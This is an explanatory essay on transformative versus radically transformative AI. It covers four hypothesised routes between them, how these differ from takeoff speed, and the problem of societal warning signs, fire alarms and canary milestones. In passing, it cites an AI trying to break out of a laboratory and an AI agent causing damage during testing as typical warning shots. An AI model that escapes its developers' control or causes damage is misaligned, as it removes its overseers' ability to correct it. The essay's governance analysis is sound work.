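# Four Paths from Transformative to Radically Transformative AI, and the Warning Signs Each Would Give

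## What transformative and radically transformative AI mean

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes society on a large scale and more or less permanently. AI policy researchers use the term alongside older ones such as artificial general intelligence, which refer to what a machine can do. TAI usually refers to the machine's effects on people, but researchers never agreed on how large those effects have to be. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed splitting the term to settle this in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022, first circulated in 2019). In their proposal, transformative AI has the potential to change life about as much as electricity did, while radically transformative AI (RTAI) has the potential to change it as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

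Distinguishing the two terms raises the question of whether society would see large AI-driven changes before the largest one. If an upheaval the size of electrification comes first, governments and ordinary people get some notice that a bigger one may follow, and perhaps some years to prepare. In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named four routes to RTAI (a radical, a rapid, an accelerated and an incremental shift) and judged the radical one, in which no smaller transformation comes first, very unlikely. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what the terms mean, which is less clear than it seems.

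### Why one word was not enough

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* what kind of AI it meant. He took the agricultural and industrial revolutions to be the most significant developments in human history, and called AI transformative if it would bring about a transition at least as significant.

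Because this definition leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. The second is AI that can do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The third is a technology built around AI that drives the transition directly, as surveillance or autonomous weapons conceivably could. Karnofsky deliberately did not require AI to match the full range of human abilities. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enormously and still be hopeless at most other things.

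This is a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition took it to mean something much smaller. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" contributed to the misunderstanding, since people who use that phrase typically mean a far more modest change. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger on those measures than anything else in the record, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

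Other writers used the same term differently. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, placed AI systems on a line from programs that do a single task, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, to superintelligence. Transformative AI sat between them, able to go beyond one narrow task but short of superintelligent. This definition is based on capability, so a system can meet it without meeting Karnofsky's, or the reverse. A chatbot that drafts letters and writes code goes beyond a single task whether or not it changes anybody's life. A single-task surveillance system that works well enough to keep a dictatorship in power for centuries would be narrow on Horowitz's line but could be transformative on Karnofsky's definition.

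Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field of that name, returned to defining transformative AI by its effects but set a lower threshold, counting AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". In a footnote he distinguished "revolutionary" impacts, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, from the mundane reorganisation of industries, and kept "transformative" for impacts of a size in between. He reasoned that a broader concept would let researchers join the wider conversation about AI, most of which concerns smaller effects, though it might also draw their attention away from the largest ones. Yet a few lines before this definition, he uses Karnofsky's words to predict that AI will probably be transformative enough this century to match the agricultural or industrial revolution, so a quick reader could take "transformative"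 in either sense.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also drew on a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe introduce AI by describing its wide range of possible effects, from the labour market to national security, but their forecasting question was about when machines would be able to outperform the median human at almost every task that is economically relevant today. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance of such machines by 2028, but that figure does not indicate how much would change as a result.

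So people who used the same terms disagreed about whether "transformative" describes the machine or its effects, and about how large the effects have to be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined the term by the machine's effects. They gave each size of effect its own name rather than choosing one.

### Three levels and three tests

The final paper also describes a third level, narrowly transformative AI, below the two already described. AI at this level could cause lasting change in one domain, such as warfare. Three tests separate the levels.

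| Level | Practically irreversible? | Breadth | Extremity | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Yes | Mainly one domain | No threshold | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | Yes | Most important aspects of life | No threshold | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI (RTAI) | Yes | Most important aspects of life | Enough to alter the long-run course of human well-being | The industrial revolution |

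People could in principle undo almost any change, but a change is practically irreversible when undoing it would take so much money or effort, or require so many people to switch at once, that nobody will do it. Economists call this lock-in. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives largely because everybody has already learned to type on it. What people can undo depends on the tools they have, so a powerful enough AI could reverse conditions that had looked permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the inequality that colonialism left behind, which RTAI might either erase or entrench.

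Breadth means how many important parts of life change. It is based largely on the idea of a general purpose technology, which economists define as one with many uses, wide adoption and many spillovers into other industries. Electricity is the standard example. A factory owner who bought electric motors could put one on each machine and rearrange the shop floor, which no longer had to follow the drive shaft of a central steam engine. Similar gains across many industries add up to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a productivity bonus, and a pervasive rise in productivity is their main indicator that a technology has reached the level of TAI.

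The productivity bonus is only an indicator. AI-driven surveillance could help to make authoritarian government very hard to remove, and autonomous weapons could contribute to a war between great powers. Either would affect most of life without making anyone more productive. The two authors accept this and say that treating the productivity bonus as the whole impact would be an oversimplification. An observer who watched only productivity statistics could therefore miss a mainly political transformation.

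Extremity is how far a change moves the basic measures of how people live. Muehlhauser's chart offers a natural way to gauge it, since RTAI would have to bend those curves about as sharply as the industrial revolution did. None of the tests has a numerical threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hoped that economists would help to supply one, for instance by working out how far AI of each level could substitute for human labour in production. Until somebody does, two careful people can assign the same change to different levels.

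### Nuclear weapons against electricity

Nuclear weapons easily pass the test of irreversibility, because the knowledge of how to build them would remain even if states dismantled every warhead. They also changed war and diplomacy profoundly. But they fall short on breadth. Farmers and nurses in 1960 did much the same work as they would have without the bomb, and it brought no economy-wide gain in productivity. Electricity is at least as hard to give up, and it passes on breadth as well, since it lit homes, drove machines, carried messages and kept food cold. It falls short on extremity because it belongs to the second industrial revolution, which was a far smaller change than the first on Muehlhauser's measures.

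That gives the intended ranking, but nuclear weapons are harder to classify than they seem. The definitions concern the *potential* for change, and a large nuclear arsenal could destroy much of what industrial civilisation has built. By that measure nuclear weapons look radically transformative, even though their effects since 1945 look narrow, which may be partly luck. Dafoe mentions the nuclear revolution alongside the industrial revolution when he describes how much AI might change, and a radical shift in power is enough to count as transformative on his definition. Unlike past technologies, future AI has no record, so we can classify it only by its potential.

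Nobody can be sure in advance which AI systems belong on which level, because the levels describe effects on society, which come after the invention. Dafoe remarks that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Inventors can be just as mistaken. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901, two years before they built their aeroplane, that men would not fly for fifty years.

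Classification is also difficult because there may not be a single system to classify. Historians do not agree that any one technology produced the industrial revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of technologies combined with other changes in society. AI is similarly less like one invention than a method that yields many, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think one human-level system could plausibly amount to RTAI, but that several different AI technologies might do so together. In the second case, there might be no single system to identify beforehand.

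### Capability, deployment and societal change

An invention that transforms society goes through three stages, which can be years apart. The first is capability, when somebody builds a system that can do a given task. The second is deployment, when firms, armies or households start to use it. Society changes only in the third stage, when people reorganise their lives and institutions around it.

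The early gap can be surprisingly long. By Dafoe's account, about ten years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the point when researchers had a compelling proof of concept and Rockefeller, a major funder, saw that it was worth serious money. A technology can also be deployed before people find its important use. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Horowitz says that because no navy was better at using battleships, the British first thought of carriers as a way to provide spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. Horowitz concludes from this case and from decades of research on military innovation that the impact of a new technology depends much more on how governments and organisations choose to use it than on the technology itself.

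Societal change is also spread out over time. In a footnote to Muehlhauser's note, Open Philanthropy suggested that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, even though most of it came later. In the same footnote, it applied this reasoning to its forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 (in the high-bar sense, roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call RTAI). The forecast meant that developments in AI might by then have more or less locked in the transformation, even if the world did not yet look different.

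The length of the warning period, the time between the arrival of TAI and the arrival of RTAI, depends on which of these stages "arrival" refers to. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory builds a system in year 0 with the potential to change society as much as electricity did. Firms are slow to reorganise around it, and productivity starts to climb across the economy only in year 12. In year 8, another laboratory builds a system with the potential for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. TAI arrives eight years before RTAI if arrival is judged by capability, but if it is judged by visible change, TAI has not yet arrived when the more powerful system is built.

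Both counts are correct. The definitions are about potential, so strictly they favour the count by capability. But the public can't notice a change before it happens, so how many years of notice TAI gives depends on which count is used.

The stages could be close together. AI can spread through computers and networks that people already own, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it might transform society much faster than electricity did. They saw a danger in that speed even if radically transformative AI never followed. When earlier general purpose technologies automated people's work, entrepreneurs found new ways to employ them, but doing so may be much harder if TAI spreads rapidly.

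### From two levels to three

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had only two levels, TAI and RTAI. By 2020 they had added a lower level, narrowly transformative AI, to cover lasting changes that stay mostly within one domain. The 2021 manuscript, which preceded publication in the journal *Futures*, keeps the three levels and is more specific about how TAI might come about, naming two plausible and relatively quick paths: scaled-up language models, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from recorded data instead of live trial and error.

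The extra level complicates the question about warning. The two authors observe that nuclear weapons did not lead to more broadly transformative technologies, at least not directly. A narrowly transformative AI might likewise not lead to anything larger, in which case people who took it as a sign that RTAI was coming would be wrong. They also allow that a radical innovation could have radically transformative effects without lesser effects coming first. In both 2020 and 2021, they called the question of when smaller transformations precede larger ones important for AI and still underexplored.

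## The four shifts and how they differ from takeoff speed

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested an answer to the question of forerunners in the 2019 manuscript, before they called the question underexplored. They described a radical shift as "very unlikely" and thought a rapid, accelerated or incremental shift was more likely. TAI comes before RTAI in each of those three shifts.

### One definition and three names

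They explained only the radical shift. They pictured a secret research programme that has a single powerful idea and deploys it suddenly, taking society straight from familiar AI to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. For the other three shifts, they gave no example, no length of time and no rule for telling one from another.

Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral candidate at Auburn University, may have defined the other three shifts in a 2019 talk in London at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, but the manuscripts don't include those definitions. *Ross Gruetzemacher* (EA Global, 2019), the page for the recording, describes a talk that proposes the split between TAI and RTAI and discusses whether to expect a period of TAI before RTAI. The description mentions none of the four shifts. The organisers planned to post a transcript but had not made one.

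The later manuscripts drop all four names but keep the question and the reason for asking it, which is that preparing for RTAI would be quite different if nothing smaller came first. They also drop the claim, made in the first version in 2019, that a radical shift is very unlikely. They conclude instead that, under current uncertainty, various scenarios for the arrival of RTAI "deserve preparation and attention".

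Two phrases in the later versions resemble the old names but mean something else. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write of RTAI emerging without "incrementally more transformative AI" before it, which rules out all three gentler routes, not just the incremental shift. They also warn of "a rapid rise of TAI", meaning that change on the scale of electricity could itself come quickly, perhaps with little warning. A rapid shift happens later, between TAI and RTAI.

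The terms TAI and RTAI stayed in use longer than the four routes between them. *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI, gives the name RTAI to the most advanced technology players can reach. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), an analysis of games played with it, associates TAI with the capabilities generative AI was then beginning to show.

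### A reconstruction with numbers

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left three of the shifts undefined, so any definition of them, including the table's, is a reconstruction. The names suggest an order from most to least abrupt. The length of the warning period and whether change speeds up during it are enough to produce that order.

An index of AI's impact on society, with made-up numbers, can illustrate the definitions. Zero means no impact, TAI arrives at 10 and RTAI arrives at 100.

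| Shift | Reconstructed definition | Rule in the example | Warning period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | TAI comes first, and impact then grows at a steady pace | 5 points a year from zero | 18 years |
| Accelerated | TAI comes first, and each year then brings more change than the last | Doubles every two years | About 6.6 years |
| Rapid | TAI comes first, but RTAI follows within about a year | Doubles every three months once TAI arrives | About ten months |
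| Radical | No TAI comes first | Goes from below 10 to 100 at once | None |

On the incremental route, the index rises by 5 a year, reaching 10 (TAI) in year 2 and 100 (RTAI) in year 20, so the warning period is (100 − 10) / 5 = 18 years. On the accelerated and rapid routes, the index grows by doubling, so the warning period depends on the ratio between the two levels. RTAI is ten times TAI, and growing tenfold takes log₂(10), or about 3.32, doublings. That takes about 6.6 years on the accelerated route, where the index doubles every two years, and about ten months on the rapid route, where it doubles every three months.

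The incremental and accelerated routes are hard to tell apart early on. One year after TAI, the index is 15 on the incremental route and about 14 on the accelerated one, and after two years it is 20 on both. An observer who then assumed a steady pace would expect RTAI in another sixteen years, but on the accelerated route it would arrive in less than five. By five years after TAI, the routes are clearly separate, with the index at 35 on the incremental route and 57 on the accelerated one.

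The result for the incremental shift depends heavily on the invented levels. If RTAI arrived at 1,000 instead of 100, its warning period would grow from 18 years to 198, while the accelerated route would take about 13 years and the rapid one about 20 months. If RTAI arrived at 20, the incremental and accelerated routes would both take two years, so the accelerated route would no longer be faster. Neither TAI nor RTAI has an actual numerical threshold, so the example can show what the length of a warning period depends on, but not how long a real one would be.

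The label "accelerated" also depends on measuring growth in points, as the reconstruction does. In percentage terms, the accelerated route is steady and the incremental one slows down. An index that doubles every two years grows by about 41 per cent every year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The incremental route flattens out on the same chart, because five points are half of 10 but only a twentieth of 100.

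### A powerful system that nobody has deployed

In the radical shift, by definition, RTAI arrives with no TAI before it, and so no earlier change in society gives warning. Whether the lack of warning follows from the absence of TAI depends on what makes something TAI.

The 2019 manuscript defined TAI as AI that would "lead to" change of the required kind, so a system counted only if the change happened. The inference is sound on that definition, because if there is no TAI, the change has not happened. The later versions define TAI as AI with the *potential* to lead to such change. A system sitting on a company's servers can have that potential even if the change has not happened.

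The same events can count as a radical shift or not, depending on whether TAI is defined by a system's potential or its realised effect. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that could change working life as much as electricity did, but keeps it for internal use. Three years later, it builds and releases a system at the level of RTAI. If TAI means potential, TAI preceded RTAI by three years and the shift was not radical. If TAI means realised effect, there was never any TAI, and the shift was as radical as possible.

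In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect a new capability to exist first inside the company that developed it, which may hold it back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Even when nobody holds a capability back, society can take a long time to change. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that AI will bring the same delays as earlier technologies, partly because a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

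A lag of this kind can change which shift people appear to be in. Suppose the index measures potential and visible effects trail it by two years. People would see change on the scale of electricity 16 years before anyone built an RTAI system on the incremental route, between four and five years before on the accelerated route, and 14 months after on the rapid route. With a lag of twenty years, which is at the short end of the range for electricity, an RTAI system would exist before TAI had visibly changed anything, even on the incremental route. The effects of RTAI would lag as well, so society might still feel the smaller change first.

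RTAI could also arrive without TAI before it, even though AI had already caused noticeable change. For example, AI might transform warfare and little else, which would make it only narrowly transformative. If RTAI came next, generals and diplomats would already have seen AI change their work.

Their example is ambiguous in the same way. A stealth research programme might leap to RTAI from a single idea, or it might work through several systems with the potential of TAI without showing them to anyone. Both would look the same from outside. The example also assumes that the release happens "suddenly". If the programme released its system slowly, industry by industry, the effects would match those of electrification before they matched those of the industrial revolution, and the early effects of RTAI itself would give people some notice.

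Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI timelines, avoids the ambiguity by counting undeployed systems. According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, she thinks of transformative AI (in a sense closer to RTAI) as software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times higher if people used it wherever it was profitable. For the four shifts, it makes more sense to count only realised changes, because the shifts are meant to show whether society gets notice, and a system that nobody outside the laboratory knows about gives it none. This also fits the 2019 wording. A radical shift is then one in which no realised change on the scale of TAI comes before RTAI, even if laboratories already had undeployed systems that could have caused one.

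### Bostrom's takeoff

In a footnote in their 2019 manuscript, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish their shifts from takeoff speed as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term. They anticipated that readers who know the literature on AI risk would be likely to take "rapid shift" to mean "fast takeoff".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from AI of about human level to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Unlike these two levels of machine ability, TAI and RTAI are defined by what happens to people. Neither requires a machine to reach human level, so the warning period could end before Bostrom's takeoff begins.

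That allows combinations which sound contradictory. Specialised systems, none close to human level overall, might transform society step by step over 18 years until the change was as large as the industrial revolution. If somebody then built a human-level system that became superintelligent in a week, an incremental shift would be followed by a fast takeoff. Or AI might matter little until a laboratory unexpectedly released a human-level system. That system could amount to RTAI by itself, which would make the shift radical. If its developers then needed forty years to reach superintelligence, the takeoff would be slow.

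The term "takeoff" causes part of the confusion. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". This definition is about influence rather than ability, so it is much closer to the four shifts. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Even under this definition, the categories of takeoff speed don't match the four shifts. The rapid and accelerated routes in the example, at ten months and 6.6 years, would both be moderate takeoffs. The incremental route, at 18 years, would fall between moderate and slow.

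*The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes two scenarios that show how a radical shift differs from a fast takeoff. In the first, which Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid explosion, and the world suddenly faces extremely advanced superintelligence. In the second, a turbocharged economy, AI drives growth in many industries, research speeds up everywhere, large numbers of people lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human level. An intelligence explosion comes only later. The takeoff could be equally fast in both scenarios, but only the silent explosion is a radical shift, because in the turbocharged economy people have already lived through an upheaval by the time the explosion starts.

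More recent work has replaced Bostrom's endpoints with more specific ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes its takeoff period from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this would take 1.5 years if a laboratory allocated its computing power as usual and no regulation slowed it down. The paper puts this period on a capability index from 0 to 1.

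We can't estimate the warning period from those 1.5 years of takeoff without knowing how much society had changed at the start and end of that period. A laboratory that used its systems mainly for its own research could go from 0 to 1 on the capability index while the impact index barely moved. The impact index could also have passed 10 long before the capability index left zero.

### Christiano's doubling test

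Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff by its effects, which seems closer to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had in mind. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that takeoff is more likely to be slow than fast. By "slow" he meant that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and that it will similarly double in eight years before it doubles in two.

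The test is meaningful only if the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise every growing economy would pass, since any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while at 3 per cent, roughly the usual rate for the world, doubling takes more than 23 years. Sarma and colleagues compare Christiano's definition with Bostrom's and point out that the two can diverge if capabilities improve rapidly inside laboratories before deployment. In that case, the takeoff might be over by Bostrom's definition before it appeared in the economic statistics Christiano's relies on.

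Christiano's test uses a milestone much larger than TAI, which is output doubling in four years. Electrification changed most of life in economies that grew by a few per cent a year, so AI could do the same without reaching that milestone. If it did so for fifteen years and output then doubled within twelve months, the takeoff would be fast on Christiano's test, but the shift would not be radical because TAI would have come fifteen years earlier. A slow takeoff could also include a radical shift. Suppose AI had little effect until one new system pushed growth to 19 per cent a year, and growth stayed there for four years before it rose further. The takeoff would be slow, but growth of 19 per cent is arguably RTAI already, and no smaller transformation would have come before it.

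Christiano's probabilities therefore can't replace the ones missing from the later manuscripts. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, even though he was the leading advocate of the gradual view. That is much higher than "very unlikely" suggests, but the two judgements concern different events, because a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense can follow years of TAI.

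Measuring output would miss a mainly political transformation, just as measuring productivity would. It can also make steady progress look sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

Human output stays at 1, while AI output starts at 1/81 and triples every year, reaching 1 after four years. Total output rises from 1.01 to 2 in that time, with yearly growth of about 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent. In the fifth year, AI output goes from 1 to 3 and total output from 2 to 4, which is the first doubling within a year. Over the preceding four years, total output grew by a factor of 1.98. The economy therefore narrowly fails Christiano's test, and its takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew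 at a constant rate.

A slightly lower growth rate would make the takeoff slow instead of fast. If AI output grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of 3, total output would almost triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as slow by a comfortable margin. The two scenarios would look like different kinds of history to someone who tracked only total output, even though one AI output curve would be only slightly steeper than the other.

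### Jumps, steep trends and short intervals

Words like "fast", "rapid" and "sudden" cause confusion largely because they cover three separate properties. A jump, or discontinuity, is a break with the earlier trend, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. Steepness is how much changes per year, whether or not the earlier rate was the same. Calendar time is how many months or years pass between two points, such as TAI and RTAI.

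Any of these can occur without the others. AI's impact might stay at 2 for a decade, jump to 10 overnight and then grow by 5 points a year, which would leave 18 years between TAI and RTAI despite the large jump. Or the index might double every three months from 0.01 onward. It would then go from TAI to RTAI in ten months without a jump, and anyone who had watched it for the previous two years could have predicted the date. An interval can also be short because its ends are close together. At 5 points a year, the index goes from 10 to 12 in less than five months.

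The four routes of the example have these properties:

| Shift | Jump off the earlier trend | Steepness, in points a year | Calendar time from TAI to RTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | None | 5 throughout | 18 years |
| Accelerated | None | Rises from about 3.5 at TAI to 35 at RTAI | 6.6 years |
| Rapid | None in the level, but the rate jumps when TAI arrives | Rises from about 28 at TAI to 277 at RTAI | Ten months |
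| Radical | A jump in realised impact | No path between the levels to measure | None |

A shift is rapid if it takes little calendar time. In the example of the rapid route, the growth rate of the index, but not its level, jumps abruptly at TAI. A rapid shift doesn't need such a jump, because an index that had always doubled every three months would give the same ten-month warning period.

Infrequent measurement can also make a rapid shift look identical to a radical one. A statistical office that published the index once a year might record 10 in one report and 160 in the next. Its chart would show a jump, even though the index had climbed steeply but continuously.

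The size of a radical jump depends on the trend before it. If impact had been growing by 5 points a year and went from 5 to 100 in a day, 19 years of progress would have arrived at once. If impact had been doubling every two years, the same jump would amount to less than nine years of progress.

In their later manuscripts, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute the case without warning signs to radical innovation, which they describe as "discontinuous technological progress". Their stealth programme shows that this is too narrow. Its engineers might improve their system a little every month for years, without any jump in its abilities, and the effects on society would still come all at once on the day of release. A jump in the technology also doesn't guarantee a lack of warning. A laboratory could make a breakthrough worth decades of progress, but if hospitals, factories and ministries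 took fifteen years to adopt it, the changes would reach the scale of electrification well before they reached that of the industrial revolution.

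## What counts as a warning sign and what it takes for one to be heeded

A change on the scale of electrification serves as a warning of a larger one only if people see it, connect it with AI and act on it. A societal warning sign is a visible change in society that AI has caused and that gives reason to expect a larger change. Suppose firms across a country stop hiring junior clerks because AI software does the work, and the software gets noticeably better every few months. That is a societal warning sign, because better software could take over other jobs too. If the software had stopped improving years ago, the loss of jobs would be just as visible, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect a larger change.

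### Milestones, warning shots and fire alarms

Many signals about AI involve no change in society. A technical milestone is something a machine does for the first time, such as beating the best human players at Go, and it can leave daily life unchanged. A warning shot is a single harmful or nearly harmful event that shows a danger before the worst case occurs. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) added the idea of a fire alarm, an event that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger.

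The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical example of a warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People never agreed on any such indicator. AI has outperformed humans at chess and Go and passed other tests that people once proposed, without convincing most of them that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent.

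Some definitions of a warning shot include the public's reaction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as an AI emergency that makes the world much more aware of the risks. An emergency that everyone ignored would not meet that definition, so asking how often people ignore warning shots would make no sense. A definition that leaves out the reaction allows us to ask that question.

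### Six links between a capability and a response

Six things have to happen before a societal warning sign does any good, and each can fail.

| Link | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| A capability exists | A breakthrough leads straight to the most powerful system, so nobody ever builds a weaker one |
| People use it | A laboratory keeps the system to itself |
| The use has an effect | Firms buy the tool but organise their work as before |
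| Somebody measures the effect | Each case is too small to report, and nobody adds the cases up |
| Observers understand it as a forerunner | Experts decide that the task was easier than they had thought |
| People act | Everyone waits for somebody else to move first |

A chain like this can be weak even if every link is fairly strong. Suppose each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Perfect statistics would make the fourth link certain, but would raise the overall chance only to about 33 per cent.

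The numbers are invented, and real links affect one another. A very large effect is easier to measure and harder to explain away, so the later links may be much stronger for a change on the scale of electrification than for a minor one. Delays also add up. If measuring a change, understanding it and acting on it took four months each, the whole process would take a year, which is longer than the entire warning period in the example of a rapid shift.

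A warning shot can skip some of the links. An AI agent that causes damage during a test may make headlines although nobody has deployed it, and reporters can learn of the damage without official statistics. But the last two links are still necessary. People have to see the incident as more than an isolated fault, and then act on it.

### Canaries

People could get earlier notice by watching capabilities instead of waiting for their effects. But AI researchers publish new results all the time, so it is hard to know which capabilities to watch. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing them, which the two researchers had introduced in a 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*. The titles refer to the canaries that coal miners used to detect bad air. Whittlestone is also one of the two researchers who distinguished TAI from RTAI.

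The method starts with a particular event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and has three steps.

1. **Ask experts for milestones.** The organisers choose experts from several fields and ask each about things they know first-hand. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, which AI reaches by overcoming it. They can then survey a larger group to check which milestones are widely accepted.
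2. **Draw a causal graph.** The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, and the experts can also specify that A is necessary for B. They may draw separate graphs and merge them after a discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. **Pick out the canaries.** A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or a bottleneck that AI has to pass to reach an important later milestone.

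Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, who had said what prevented the machine learning of the time from reaching that level. They then drew arrows between the milestones. One path, for example, runs from handling abstract concepts to accounting for things that can't be observed, and from there to reasoning about causes.

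Cremer and Whittlestone identified three candidate canaries from the graph. The first is the ability to form abstract representations that separate the features of an input. They thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depended on it. The second is flexible memory, which they expected to make three more abilities possible: learning from changing data, learning continually, and revising old interpretations in light of new information. The first canary therefore leads to at least seven other milestones, four directly and three through memory. The third is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

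This was only a trial. The two researchers drew the map alone, although the method's value is supposed to come from a group of experts arguing over it. A canary is also useful only if people can tell when AI has reached it, and later progress suggests this may be difficult. Language models now handle grammar and a great deal of mathematics, but it would be hard to say when they acquired the representations that were supposed to come first.

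Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other limits. A map of what to build next could help developers build it faster. The method also assumes that some time passes between a canary and the milestones that depend on it, though they accept that progress could be very rapid. They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, despite some false alarms, because missing a major change would be worse than watching the wrong milestone.

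### Why smoke is not a fire alarm

If experts agreed in advance on what a milestone would mean, they would have something close to a fire alarm. Yudkowsky doubts that they will ever have one for AGI. His argument starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

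The usual explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one because nobody will think them foolish for it.

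Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that signs of AGI will always be ambiguous, more like smoke than a fire alarm. One reason is that a technology can look equally distant to most people whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed researchers know, not on what the average researcher knows.

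Another reason is that each AI success can be explained both by progress in AI and by the task being easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play excellent chess without much general intelligence. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated, so sceptics can usually give the second explanation, and they will often be right.

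Yudkowsky also doubts that confident forecasts of distant AGI come from any real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey in which researchers' combined forecast gave machines even odds of being able to do every occupation in 121 years, but every task in 44. One reader of the essay offered another explanation for that gap. The researchers asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for several individual ones, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

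His argument is stronger for technical milestones than for societal warning signs. A chess program can win by a shortcut, but if half the accountants in a country lose their jobs, the change is real whether or not the software is truly intelligent. People can still argue about whether it will lead to something larger. Those who lived through electrification could not tell from the new lights and motors alone whether another industrial revolution was coming.

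Another reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised responding to them since childhood. If so, a society might be able to create an alarm for AI by choosing a fairly arbitrary threshold and rehearsing what to do when AI crosses it.

### The incidents of 2026

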